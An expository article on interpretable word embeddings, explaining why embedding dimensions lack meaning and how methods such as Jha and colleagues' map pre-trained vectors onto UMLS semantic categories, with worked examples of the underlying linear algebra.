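# Interpretable word embeddings: mapping pre-trained vectors onto expert categories

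## Why the dimensions of a word embedding have no readable meaning

A word embedding represents a word as a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers that a computer program learns from a large body of text. Words with related meanings end up with similar vectors, which makes embeddings useful in search, translation and text classification. But no single number in the list means anything to a human reader. The 57th number for "insulin" may be 0.3, but a reader cannot tell from this that insulin is a hormone or a medicine. In an interpretable word embedding, each position has a readable meaning. One family of methods, most of them dating from 2017 to 2022, starts with a trained embedding and maps its vectors onto categories drawn up by people, such as "Hormone" or "Disease or Syndrome".

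### How a program learns the vectors

Word embeddings rest on the idea that words occurring in similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. Prouteau, Dugué and Guillot (2024), in *From Communities to Interpretable Network and Word Embedding*, trace this idea to two linguists of the 1950s, Z. S. Harris and J. R. Firth.

Word2vec, which a team at Google published in 2013, turns the idea into a guessing task. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) describes two versions. CBOW (continuous bag of words) guesses a word from the average of the vectors around it, and skip-gram guesses the neighbours from the word. Skip-gram keeps two vectors for every word, a word vector for when it is the middle word and a context vector for when it is a neighbour. To estimate how likely one word is to appear near another, the model takes the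 inner product of the middle word's word vector and the neighbour's context vector, which means multiplying them position by position and adding up the results. Computing an exact probability requires a sum over the whole vocabulary, so *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) substitutes negative sampling, a task that takes less computation. For each real pair of neighbours, the program draws between 2 and 20 random words, then adjusts the vectors so that the inner product rises for the real neighbour and falls for the random words.

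GloVe starts from counts instead. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, tabulated how often each word j occurs near each word i, a number they call Xᵢⱼ. In a corpus of 6 billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" about a twelfth as likely. For "water" and "fashion", which do not separate ice from steam, the ratio was close to 1. Ratios of this kind carry meaning, and a logarithm turns a ratio into a difference, which vectors can express. GloVe therefore looks for word vectors w and context vectors c such that

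wᵢ · cⱼ + aᵢ + bⱼ ≈ log Xᵢⱼ

where a and b are single numbers that absorb how common each word is. The program minimises the squared error over all pairs and gives rare pairs less weight.

Both programs produce static embeddings, with one fixed vector per word. Later models such as BERT compute a new vector for every occurrence of a word, but researchers still train static vectors. *A New Pair of GloVes* (2025) presents one set trained on 11.9 billion words of newswire and 2024 Wikipedia, about twice the amount used in 2014, and a second set trained on a more varied collection.

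The usual way to compare two words is cosine similarity, the inner product of their vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Directions in the space also carry meaning. For example, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". This regularity persists even when every word pair that shares the relation is removed from the training text. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) set out to explain this observation from co-occurrence statistics. The space therefore holds information that people would recognise, but that information does not lie along the axes.

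### Rotating the space

Park, Bak and Oh (2017), in *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, looked at the words with the highest values on randomly chosen dimensions of a skip-gram embedding. One dimension gave "householder, asked, indicted, there, ethnic", another "mining, footballer, population, laps, settled". The reason is geometric, and two dimensions are enough to show it. Take three invented vectors and turn the whole plane by about 53 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y):

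| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| insulin | (4, 3) | (0, 5) |
| glucagon | (3, 4) | (−1.4, 4.8) |
| aspirin | (4, −3) | (4.8, 1.4) |

Suppose that the first axis originally stood for "medicine" and the second for "hormone". Insulin and aspirin then both scored 4 as medicines. After the rotation, insulin's first coordinate is 0 and aspirin's is 4.8, so the label "medicine" no longer fits the first axis. The inner products are the same in both columns: 24 for insulin and glucagon, 7 for insulin and aspirin, and 0 for glucagon and aspirin. All the vectors keep their length of 5, so the cosines stay at 0.96, 0.28 and 0. Someone who sees only these similarities cannot tell which column is the original.

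A rotation multiplies every vector by an orthogonal matrix Q, which means that QQᵀ is the identity matrix. For row vectors u and v with any number of dimensions, (uQ) · (vQ) = uQQᵀvᵀ = u · v, so the rotation leaves dot products unchanged. *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding* (Yin and Shen, 2018) therefore treats two embeddings as essentially identical if a rotation takes one to the other.

Similarity therefore singles out no axes, and neither does training, because the objectives of word2vec and GloVe depend on the vectors only through inner products between word vectors and context vectors. Rotating both sets together leaves the fit to the text unchanged. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019) show in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* that transformations other than rotations also preserve the fit. Doubling the first coordinate of every word vector and halving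 the first coordinate of every context vector keeps all the products the same, but the cosine between insulin and aspirin in the "before" column rises from 0.28 to 0.75. An invertible 300-by-300 matrix has 90,000 free numbers. By their count, 44,850 of these belong to rotations and one to a uniform change of scale, neither of which affects a cosine. The other 45,149 change the cosines without changing the training objective.

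Accidents such as the random starting values determine which of the equally good solutions training produces. In *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, Zobnin (2017) proved that two training runs which agree on the similarities between words must differ by something close to a rotation. He also trained the same kind of model twice on Russian Wikipedia and compared the 50 highest and 50 lowest words on each dimension. The two runs shared far fewer of these words on their raw dimensions than on their leading dimensions after he rotated both spaces to a standard orientation. Researchers who study the stability of embeddings across runs avoid raw coordinates for the same reason and, according to *Word Embeddings* (2020), rely on quantities that rotation does not change.

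A dimension can still be readable by chance. One of the five that Park and colleagues printed has "two", "three" and "four" among its top words. But such cases were rare among the 300 dimensions, and Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, describe meaning in these spaces as spread broadly and unevenly across dimensions.

### From coordinates to category scores

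Jha, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Word Embeddings For Medical Domain*, ask to what extent the vector for "insulin" expresses the property of being a pharmacologic substance and to what extent that of being a hormone. An ordinary embedding places "insulin" close to "diabetes mellitus", but no coordinate shows how strongly the vector expresses either property.

Stated formally, the task starts from a table E with V rows, one per word, and d columns, one per dimension. The aim is a transformation matrix W, with d rows and m columns, such that

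S = EW

is a table of V words by m category scores. Each column of W is a direction in the original space that stands for one category, and a word's score is the inner product of its vector with that direction. In the toy example, let W have the column (0.6, 0.8) for "Pharmacologic Substance" and (−0.8, 0.6) for "Hormone". Applied to the rotated vectors, it gives insulin the scores 4 and 3, glucagon 3 and 4, and aspirin 4 and −3. The readable numbers are back.

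That W was easy to find because the table already contained the answer. The similarities between real vectors don't identify any direction as "Hormone", so people have to supply that knowledge. Jha and colleagues took it from expert definitions and a medical knowledge graph, and mapped 300 dimensions onto 133 categories. Şenel and colleagues used lists of words sorted into 110 categories, for a vocabulary of 50,000 words.

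In the medical experiment, insulin scored highest on "Pharmacologic Substance" and relatively high on "Hormone". Jha and colleagues cautiously suggest that the original embedding captured the first property more strongly than the second. This interpretation holds only if the two columns of W are on the same scale. Doubling the length of one column doubles every score in that category without changing what the embedding contains. Comparing insulin with aspirin on "Hormone" alone is safer, since both scores come from the same column.

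A useful map must produce readable dimensions, which need their own measures, and vectors that still work for the tasks the original ones served. The second requirement is harder to meet than the rotation argument might suggest. The inner product of two transformed vectors is uWWᵀvᵀ, which equals u · v for all u and v only if WWᵀ is the identity matrix. This is impossible when there are fewer categories than dimensions. A map from 300 dimensions to 133 sends at least 167 independent directions to zero, which removes any differences between words along those directions. How much this loss affects performance has to be tested empirically.

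### Checking that the vectors still work

Three kinds of test recur throughout this literature. In a word similarity test, people have rated pairs of words for closeness of meaning: 353 pairs in WordSim-353, 3,000 in MEN. The experimenter computes the cosine for each pair and compares the two rankings by Spearman correlation. With n pairs and no ties, that is

ρ = 1 − 6Σδ² / (n(n² − 1))

where δ is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings −1 and unrelated ones a value near 0. Pennington and colleagues reported 0.66 on WordSim-353 for 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, but only 0.38 on a set of rare words. The choice of test set matters in another way too. SimLex-999 asks about similarity proper, so that "coffee" and "cup", which are related but not alike, should score low.

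Word analogy tests consist of questions such as "Athens is to Greece as Berlin is to what?" The program computes Greece − Athens + Berlin and returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result, excluding the three words in the question. The standard set, from Mikolov and colleagues, has 8,869 semantic and 10,675 syntactic questions. Only the exact word counts as correct, so a synonym is an error. GloVe's best accuracy in 2014 was 75%.

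The third test is classification. The experimenter averages the word vectors in each sentence and trains a simple classifier on the averages, for example to separate favourable from unfavourable film reviews. A common data set has 6,920 sentences for training, 872 for tuning and 1,821 for testing. Classification is closer to practical use than the similarity and analogy tests, but it is a weaker check of whether the geometry has been preserved. Similarity and analogy scores depend directly on the cosines, whereas a linear classifier learns one weight per coordinate, and after any invertible linear map another set of weights gives the same decisions.

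Park and colleagues rotated a skip-gram embedding in four different ways. Its scores for similarity (0.374), semantic analogy (0.668) and syntactic analogy (0.652) did not change, while accuracy on film reviews moved from 0.741 to 0.744. They also tried oblique rotations, which let the axes depart from right angles and so change the cosines. With two of these, similarity rose to 0.422 and syntactic analogy fell to 0.624, although the rotations had added no new knowledge to the vectors. Carrington and colleagues warn that one embedding may outscore another largely because of an arbitrary choice among equally good solutions. A small gain after mapping an embedding onto expert categories is therefore weak evidence that the categories produced it.

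### Sparse vectors, rotated vectors and retrofitting

Two other lines of work have aims that sound similar. The first makes dimensions more coherent without deciding beforehand what they should mean. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) converts ordinary vectors into longer ones in which each word has nonzero values on only a few dimensions. Park and colleagues keep the original 300 dimensions and rotate them until each word and each dimension has few large values. The top words on one of their rotated dimensions are "twitter, facebook, youtube, myspace, internet", which are much more coherent than "householder, asked, indicted". Somebody still has to read each list and name the dimension, and there may be no dimension for "Hormone". *Word Equations* (2020) is a partial exception, as it describes a sparse method whose dimensions are interpretable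 from the outset but which reconstructs the original vectors slightly less accurately.

Retrofitting does use knowledge compiled by people, but to improve the vectors, not to label them. Faruqui, Dodge and colleagues (2014), in *Retrofitting Word Vectors to Semantic Lexicons*, take a lexicon that links related words and look for new vectors q that stay near the old vectors q̂ and also near their linked neighbours, by minimising

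Σᵢ [ αᵢ‖qᵢ − q̂ᵢ‖² + Σⱼ βᵢⱼ‖qᵢ − qⱼ‖² ]

where j runs over the neighbours of word i. With the weights they chose, each step moves a word to the midpoint between its original vector and the average of its neighbours. Links from a database of paraphrases raised the accuracy of skip-gram vectors on a synonym test from 85.3% to 96.0%; links between WordNet synonyms cost GloVe 12.4 points on syntactic analogies. Either way the dimensions stay nameless. Every term in the sum is a distance, a rotation of all the vectors together leaves every distance unchanged, and so the axes of a retrofitted embedding are as arbitrary as they were before.

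## Category vectors from expert definitions and a knowledge graph

Jha and colleagues first compute a category vector for each category, a weighted average that represents the category as a point in the original 300-dimensional embedding space. They then look for a transformation matrix that maps each category vector to its own axis. The names of the new dimensions depend on the category vectors. If the vector for "Hormone" ends up among the enzymes, the dimension called "Hormone" will measure something else.

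### UMLS and MeSH

The words and categories in this experiment both come from the US National Library of Medicine. Medical Subject Headings (MeSH) is the library's list of approved terms for describing what a biomedical article is about. The library revises the list every year, according to Dublin Core, a body that sets standards for describing documents. Subject experts attach MeSH terms to every article in MEDLINE, a bibliographic database that held more than 24 million records when Jha and colleagues used it. The library's *MeSH Tree Structures* arranges the terms as trees in 16 branches, including anatomy, organisms and diseases, with up to twelve levels from general to specific.

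The National Library of Medicine also produces the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which connects MeSH with other medical vocabularies. Its Metathesaurus groups names that mean the same thing into concepts. By the library's count, the 2026AA release has about 3.53 million concepts and 18.06 million names from 195 vocabularies. To organize these concepts, UMLS also has a Semantic Network. According to the library's *UMLS Semantic Network*, it consists of broad subject categories, called semantic types, and relations between them. The library's reference manual lists 133 types and 54 relations.

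Every concept has at least one semantic type, and very few have as many as five, according to a tutorial from the National Library of Medicine. The library assigns the most specific type available. In its *Semantic Types*, for example, "trout" is a fish and not merely an animal. The types are more detailed in some areas than in others. The library notes that "Macaca", the genus of the macaques, counts as a "Mammal" because there is no type for primates. A category space built on these types therefore has no primate axis.

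Some overlap between categories is deliberate. The National Library of Medicine's *UMLS Semantic Network* (1994), the documentation for the 1993 edition, explains that chemicals appear in the network twice, once by structure and once by function. Almost every chemical term therefore has at least two types. Editors also revise the list of types. The 1993 edition merged "Sign" and "Symptom" into one type, dropped "Gene Product" and had 132 types in total.

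Jha and colleagues trained CBOW on MEDLINE, and GloVe for comparison, which gave each MeSH term a vector of 300 numbers. Training produces no vectors for the semantic types, but each type has a written definition and a place in a hierarchy of "is a" links, according to a fact sheet from the National Library of Medicine.

### From a definition to a vector

The definition serves as raw material. Jha and colleagues pick out the medical concepts that occur in it and look up their vectors. Since a definition contains only a few such concepts, they add neighbours from a biomedical knowledge graph in which "is a" links form a tree. The neighbours of a concept are its parents, its children and its siblings, meaning the other children of the same parent. The category vector is the point that minimises the total squared distance to all of these, with a smaller weight for the neighbours. Over all categories,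 the loss is

L = Σᵢ Σⱼ [ ‖cᵢ − vᵢⱼ‖² + α Σₖ ‖cᵢ − vᵢⱼₖ‖² ]

where cᵢ is the vector for category i, vᵢⱼ the vector of the j-th concept in its definition, and vᵢⱼₖ the vector of that concept's k-th neighbour. They set the weight α to 0.1 by experiment.

Each category appears in its own part of the sum, so the program can solve for one at a time. At the minimum the derivative with respect to cᵢ is zero:

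Σⱼ [ (cᵢ − vᵢⱼ) + α Σₖ (cᵢ − vᵢⱼₖ) ] = 0

Collecting the terms with cᵢ on one side gives

cᵢ = Σⱼ ( vᵢⱼ + α Σₖ vᵢⱼₖ ) / ( J + α Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ )

where J is the number of concepts in the definition and Kᵢⱼ the number of neighbours of the j-th concept. This is a weighted mean, in which a concept from the definition counts 1 and each neighbour counts 0.1.

For example, suppose a definition contains two concepts with the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the graph adds three neighbours with the vectors (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The concept vectors add up to (1.8, 0.6). The neighbour vectors add up to (1.4, 2.4), which becomes (0.14, 0.24) when each neighbour has a weight of 0.1. Adding the two results gives (1.94, 0.84), and dividing by the total weight of 2 + 0.3 = 2.3 gives a category vector of about (0.84, 0.37). Without the neighbours it would be (0.9, 0.3), so they turn it by about 5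 degrees.

They have also shortened it slightly, from 0.95 to 0.92, although all five vectors have length 1. The average of length-1 vectors that point in different directions is always shorter than 1, and the formula does not rescale it. A category with varied members therefore tends to get a shorter vector than a category with similar members.

This calculation keeps every concept vector fixed and only places a new category vector among them, whereas retrofitting changes the word vectors themselves. The loss has no term that separates the categories, so two categories whose definitions contain the same concepts get the same vector, even if experts distinguish them sharply.

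Each neighbour has a weight of 0.1, so a concept with K neighbours contributes a weight of 1 for itself and 0.1K for its neighbours. The neighbours together outweigh the concept when there are more than ten of them, and 30 neighbours hold three quarters of the weight. For example, suppose a definition contains a single concept at (1, 0) whose neighbours all lie at (0, 1). Ten neighbours put the category vector at (0.5, 0.5), and thirty put it at (0.25, 0.75), much closer to the neighbours than to the only concept the experts wrote down.

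Concepts with many neighbours can also outweigh the rest of the definition. If one concept has 40 neighbours and another has 2, the weights are 5 and 1.2, so the first concept and its neighbours account for 81% of the total weight. A neighbour that two definition concepts share counts twice. Jha and colleagues do not report how many neighbours their concepts had, so it is hard to say how often this happened. Dividing α by the number of neighbours would cap their combined influence, as the weights in retrofitting do.

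### What else a definition contains

Readers can tell the subject of a definition from the other things it mentions, but averaging the vectors of its concepts loses that distinction. The example that Jha and colleagues print in full, "Disease or Syndrome", begins with a condition that interferes with the normal activity of an organism, then mentions the abnormal functioning of "systems, parts, or organs" and "a complex of symptoms". Organs and symptoms have their own semantic types. Their vectors probably lie near those of diseases, since the words occur in the same articles, but a direction built from them measures how closely a term relates to disease rather than whether it is one, so "kidney" could score well.

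The last two sentences of the definition are instructions for the people who assign types. Under the first, a disease with a modifier such as "acute" or "prolonged" still gets this type. Under the second, an anatomical abnormality with a pathological manifestation gets this type and another one. The example given, "Diabetic Cataract", is the only specific disease in the definition, and the experts chose it because it belongs to two categories. The National Library of Medicine's 1993 wording had neither sentence and ended with a list of examples, including "Diabetes Mellitus" and "Nephrotic Syndrome", which would have been far better to average.

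Exclusions are worse, because they contribute the opposite of what the definition means. The 1993 edition has plenty of them:

| Semantic type | Part of the definition | What an average would take in |
|---|---|---|
| Carbohydrate | "Excluded are glycolipids" | glycolipids |
| Animal | no stiff cell walls, plastids or photosynthetic pigments | features of plants |
| Fungus | no chlorophyll | chlorophyll |
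| Alga | contains chlorophyll, forms no embryos | chlorophyll and embryos |
| Biologically Active Substance | "Hormone", "Enzyme" and "Vitamin" among its child types | members of narrower categories |

The presence or absence of chlorophyll helps to tell an alga from a fungus, but in an average of word vectors, the word "chlorophyll" moves both categories in the same direction. Most of the distinctive words in the definition of "Animal" concern plants. The entry for "Biologically Active Substance" contains no exclusion, but it pulls the broad category towards "Hormone", making the two harder to separate later. Later editions changed some of the wording, so these entries are not a record of the text used in the 2018 experiment. They do show a normal way of writing definitions, and Jha and colleagues describe no step for detecting and removing exclusions.

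Only concepts with a vector can enter the average. "Disease" qualifies, since it is a MeSH term with its own record, the National Library of Medicine's *Disease*. The experiment's vocabulary also includes "acute disease", but the paper does not explain whether "acute" alone would count as a match. Definitions of very general types may match no concepts at all. The National Library of Medicine defined "Event" in 1993 as "a broad type for grouping activities, processes and states". If none of those words matches a MeSH term, J is 0, there are no neighbours to add, and the formula divides zero by zero. Jha and colleagues give no rule for this case and do not report how many concepts they found per definition.

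### Neighbours from other categories

Adding neighbours rests on the assumption that concepts close to each other in the hierarchy share much of their meaning. By that reasoning, a parent or child, one step away, should count more than a sibling, two steps away, but all three get the same weight, 0.1. Children are also safer to add than parents or siblings, because anything below a disease through genuine "is a" links is also a disease, while a parent can be more general than the category itself and a sibling can have a different semantic type.

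Hierarchies made for practical use contain other kinds of links too. In the MeSH tree that the National Library of Medicine documented in 1994, "Amniotic Fluid" is a child of "Embryo". The fluid surrounds the embryo but is not a kind of embryo, and the two have different semantic types, "Body Substance" and "Embryonic Structure". By then the library had labelled the links in several parts of MeSH, so in those parts it is possible to keep the "is a" links and discard the rest. The trees were never meant as a strict classification; the library calls them arrangements for the convenience of people who index documents or search the literature. Nelson, Johnston and Humphreys (2001) add in *Relationships in Medical Subject Headings (MeSH)* that a descriptor, the basic unit of the vocabulary, can group several concepts, so even one MeSH vector may stand for more than one thing.

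Jha and colleagues do not name their graph, but it is plausibly the MeSH tree, since their vectors are for MeSH terms. If so, errors in the definitions and the tree can compound. For example, with the 1993 wording, "Alga" would include embryos, which algae do not form, and through them amniotic fluid.

Adding neighbours still improved accuracy when Jha and colleagues tested the finished map, probably because averaging partly cancels unrelated errors and keeps what the concepts have in common. Since each definition has only a handful of concepts, many imperfect neighbours can be better than none. Using only neighbours of the right semantic type would remove much of the noise, but it would require the type assignments, which Jha and colleagues had reserved as the correct answers for that test.

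### Averaging members of a category

When a list of a category's members is available, the wording of its definition no longer matters. *Finding Interpretable Concept Spaces in Node Embeddings using Knowledge Bases* (Idahl, Khosla and Anand, 2019) takes members from YAGO, a knowledge base built automatically from Wikipedia. Each article is an entity in YAGO and belongs to one or more classes in a hierarchy. Albert Einstein, for example, is a theoretical physicist, a physicist, a scientist and a person.

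The embeddings in this study represent Wikipedia pages and come from the hyperlinks between them. One method, DeepWalk, follows random links from page to page and feeds the resulting sequences to skip-gram as if they were sentences. The other, LINE, puts pages close together if they link to each other or have similar neighbours.

The simpler of two procedures computes a "concept centre", the mean of the vectors of all known members, and scores a page by its distance from that centre. The formula is the same as that of Jha and colleagues, except that it uses members instead of definition concepts and leaves out neighbours. Several methods for ordinary words average word lists in the same way. For Einstein, the procedure ranked the concepts correctly, but with LINE the concepts that applied scored barely better than those that did not.

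To widen the gap, Idahl and colleagues learned a separate linear map for each concept. Training uses triplets of a member a, a second member p and an outsider n, with the loss

max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

where d is the distance after the map. The loss is zero once the outsider is farther from a than the fellow member is, by at least the margin m. If the fellow member is at distance 1, the outsider at 2.5 and the margin is 2, the loss is 0.5 and the map has to change. The taxonomy determines the margin. For "theoretical physicists", other physicists have a margin of 1, and scientists outside physics have a margin of 2. The program drew 10,000 triplets for each concept.

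The two methods treat closely related items outside a category in opposite ways. Idahl and colleagues use a physicist who is not a theoretical physicist as a counterexample and keep it at a distance from the category. The medical method moves the category vector toward sibling concepts, whether or not they belong to the category. Counterexamples suit a category space better because its axes have to separate similar categories.

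With DeepWalk vectors, the learned maps clearly separated concepts that applied from those that did not. The error was high for broad concepts such as "person" and "organization", lower for "scientist" and small for "theoretical physicist". Idahl and colleagues suspect that a linear map is too simple for broad concepts. If this carries over to medical terms, "Vitamin" should work better as a dimension than "Event" or "Disease or Syndrome", but Jha and colleagues report accuracy only for all categories combined.

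The evidence on individual pages is thin, covering only Einstein and Donald Trump. In one of the original embedding spaces, Trump's best-ranked concept was "leaders of organizations". The description is correct, but YAGO does not list him under it. Idahl and colleagues take this as a sign that the embedding contains knowledge missing from YAGO. A score that conflicts with the knowledge graph is therefore not always a mistake in the embedding.

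### Labelling dimensions that already exist

A knowledge graph can also be used to name dimensions that have already been learned. *Understanding the Semantic Content of Sparse Word Embeddings* (Balogh, Berend and colleagues, 2020) converts 300-dimensional GloVe vectors into sparse vectors with 1,000 dimensions, on which an average word has about 53 nonzero values. It then looks for the ConceptNet concept that best matches each dimension. ConceptNet, presented in *ConceptNet 5.5* (2016), is an open multilingual graph of general knowledge. Each entry connects two words or phrases by a labelled relation, for example "lemon", "has property", "sour".

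The match depends on how many words the two have in common. For a concept c and a dimension b, the score is

max( 0, ln[ P(c, b) / (P(c) P(b)) ] / (−ln P(c, b)) )

where P(c) is the share of words that ConceptNet connects to the concept, P(b) the share with a nonzero value on the dimension, and P(c, b) the share for which both hold. Suppose that ConceptNet connects 500 of 50,000 words to "farm", that 1,000 words are nonzero on some dimension, and that 200 words are in both groups. Chance alone would put 10 words in both. The ratio is 20 and the score is 3.00 / 5.52, or 0.54. A perfect overlap scores 1, and an overlap no larger than chance scores 0. Each dimension takes the label with the highest score, and if every score is 0 it stays without a label.

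To test the labels, Balogh and colleagues hid 40% of each concept's words before assigning the labels. On average, 45% to 50% of the hidden words were nonzero on a dimension labeled with their concept. About 5% would be nonzero on a single random dimension, though a concept can label several dimensions, which raises the chance level. Precision was much weaker, and a measure that combines it with the recovery of hidden words was only 0.07 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

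Part of the shortfall comes from gaps in the graph. One dimension labelled "car" has "tesla", "roadster" and "musk" among its top words, but ConceptNet does not connect "tesla" to "car". Other labels are wrong. A dimension labelled "Greek mythology" has the top words "porgy, tchaikovsky, bluebeard, falstaff, ariadne", which relate to opera.

As a second check, they measured path lengths in ConceptNet. On 66% to 73% of the dimensions, depending on how they had made the vectors sparse, the ten top words were closer to each other than ten words with a value of zero were. On a dimension labelled "farm", the average path was 1.87 steps between the top words and 3.96 between the zero-value words. But short paths can be misleading when a word along the way has two meanings. For example, one route goes from "trad" through "music" and "rock" to the French word for geology and then to "volcanologist".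 Using parents, children and siblings from a graph of everyday words carries the same risk, which should be smaller in a medical vocabulary with controlled terms.

In this approach, the graph does not influence the dimensions, and several dimensions can share one label. The study's contribution to the medical case is an estimate of how closely a general graph and an embedding made from text agree when neither is fitted to the other.

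### Relations as categories

*Towards Interpretable Embeddings* (Jain, Domingues and colleagues, 2025) categorizes entities by what they are, as semantic types and YAGO classes do, and also by other facts, such as where a person was born or which prizes a scientist has won. Its method, InterpretE, starts from knowledge graph embeddings, which represent the entities of a graph as vectors and are mainly used to predict missing links. InterpretE pairs a frequent relation with a frequent value, for example "was born in" with "Europe", and labels each entity 1 if the graph contains that fact about it and 0 if not.

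For each such pair they train a support vector machine, a classifier that fits the boundary with the widest possible gap between the two groups. With a flat boundary, an entity's coordinate on the new dimension is w · u + b, which shows which side of the boundary its vector u lies on and how far away it is. The direction w corresponds to a column of W, but it is computed from both members and non-members, unlike an average of the members.

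Jain and colleagues tested the classifiers on 20% of the entities, which they had kept out of training, and measured agreement with the graph by Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p − q) / (1 − q)

where p is the observed agreement and q the agreement expected by chance. The correction matters because the groups are often unequal. The United States, for instance, accounts for 57.8% of the location facts about organisations in their version of YAGO, so that a classifier could look good by always answering "United States", but its kappa would be 0. Across five kinds of embedding, kappa was 0.99 or 1 for gender, between 0.84 and 0.98 for six major science prizes, and between 0.65 and 0.72 for five film genres.

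These values are high partly because the embedding models learned from the same graph that supplied the labels. The classifiers therefore recover facts that the vectors were trained to represent. In the medical experiment, the vectors come from MEDLINE and the categories from UMLS, so agreement is harder to reach and more informative.

Choosing the categories took a lot of manual analysis. In YAGO, 87.65% of the "plays for" facts duplicated "is affiliated to" facts, so Jain and colleagues kept only one of the two relations to avoid near-identical dimensions. They also merged cities into countries or continents to get enough examples. In their reply to reviewers, they say they avoided relations with fewer than 100 entities and did not measure how the frequency threshold affects the results. The method is therefore untested on rare categories, which an expert might care about most.

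Jain and colleagues also tried to automate the choice of dimensions by giving a language model, Mistral-7B, facts from the graph and asking it for 20 suitable dimensions. Some answers were usable, such as "has won a prize or award", but another prompt returned a list of countries and international organisations. Because the answers were inconsistent, they went back to counting frequencies. Mistral-7B is a small model from 2023, so its failure is weak evidence about how well current models could do this task.

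## Learning the map from embeddings to categories

Once every category has a vector, Jha and colleagues keep those vectors fixed and look for the transformation matrix W. They place the 133 category vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix C, which has 300 rows, like W. The program then minimises

‖WᵀC − I‖² + β‖WᵀW − I‖²

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries. The weight β is 0.2, a value they chose by experiment.

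### The category term and the orthogonality penalty

Each entry of WᵀC is the score of one category vector on one dimension. The category term, ‖WᵀC − I‖², ties each dimension to its name. It is zero when every category scores 1 on its own dimension and 0 on the other 132. Real categories may not be independent, so Jha and colleagues treat the identity matrix as a target rather than a strict condition.

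The entries of WᵀW are the inner products of the columns of W, so the orthogonality penalty, ‖WᵀW − I‖², is zero when all columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The penalty is meant to retain information from the original vectors. A paper on image recognition, *Can We Gain More from Orthogonality Regularizations in Training Deep CNNs?* (2018), calls the same penalty "soft orthogonality" and notes that it cannot reach zero when W has more columns than rows. A 300-dimensional space can hold 133 columns at right angles, but with 400 categories the penalty could never fall below 100.

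The program improves W by gradient descent. It computes

2C(CᵀW − I) + 4βW(WᵀW − I)

and subtracts 0.001 times the result from W, over and over. Suppose that the vector for "Enzyme" scores 0.3 on the "Hormone" dimension, where the target is 0. The step then subtracts a small multiple of the "Enzyme" vector from the "Hormone" column. The penalty works on the columns in the same way: if two of them have a positive inner product, each loses a little of the other, and a column longer than 1 gets shorter.

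This objective does not include word vectors directly. The vector for "insulin" influences W only if "insulin" occurs in a definition or is a neighbour of a concept that occurs in one. All other words get their scores from a map fitted to 133 points, and their own vectors have no effect on the fit.

### When the two terms conflict

Jha and colleagues do not discuss whether one matrix can satisfy both terms, but linear algebra gives the answer. Suppose that WᵀC = I and WᵀW = I. Any category vector splits into a part that the columns of W can express and a remainder perpendicular to all of them. For the whole matrix, the expressible part is WWᵀC, which equals W because WᵀC = I. With N for the remainders,

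C = W + N, where WᵀN = 0

The Gram matrix of the categories is the table of all inner products between category vectors. It becomes

CᵀC = WᵀW + NᵀN = I + NᵀN

because the cross terms vanish. NᵀN has no negative eigenvalues, so no eigenvalue of CᵀC may be below 1. In other words, if someone mixes the category vectors with any positive or negative weights whose squares add up to 1, the mixture must have a length of at least 1. The converse also holds if the space has one spare dimension for every eigenvalue above 1. That requires at most 133 + 133 = 266 dimensions, and the medical embedding has 300.

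Overlapping categories easily fail this condition. For example, two category vectors of length 1, say "Pharmacologic Substance" and "Hormone", might have a cosine of 0.6. Mixing them with weights 0.71 and −0.71 gives a multiple of their difference, with a squared length of only 0.4. The eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4, so the terms conflict. When all category vectors have length 1, any overlap causes a conflict. Their eigenvalues average exactly 1, so at least one is below 1 unless all the categories are at right angles. Some UMLS categories overlap by design, because UMLS classifies chemicals by both structure and function.

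The weight β then settles the compromise. For the pair above, in a space of three or more dimensions, the best possible W gives these scores:

| Weight β | Category's score on its own dimension | Its score on the other dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| very large | 0.82 | 0.18 |

A weight of only 0.2 causes almost three quarters of the leakage that a very large weight would cause. Two categories with identical vectors cannot be separated at any weight, because no column can give the same vector both a 1 and a 0. The category term is smallest when both dimensions give that vector 0.5.

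The conflict also depends on the units of the embedding. Doubling the length of every vector leaves all cosines unchanged but multiplies the eigenvalues by four, to 6.4 and 1.6, so both terms can be zero. However, the shortest column that satisfies the category term is then only 0.625 long, and the penalty requires a length of 1. The difference has to come from directions perpendicular to every category vector, which make up 61% of the column's squared length. A word's "Hormone" score then depends partly on features unrelated to hormones or any other category. Gradient descent doesn't correct this, because its steps only add multiples of category vectors and of existing columns, so whatever lies outside the category vectors comes from the starting values of W. Jha and colleagues report neither the starting values nor the lengths of their category vectors, so it is unclear which of the two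 problems they had.

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) use a very similar objective for image models in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*. They look for directions inside a neural network that represent concepts such as "beard" and "necktie". In photographs of celebrities, both occur mostly on men, so directions learned separately come out similar, and adding "necktie" to a generated face may also add a moustache. To prevent this, they add the same orthogonality penalty to a term that fits each direction to labelled images. They describe the two goals as "potentially competing" and expect a very large weight on the penalty to produce more or less random directions at right angles.

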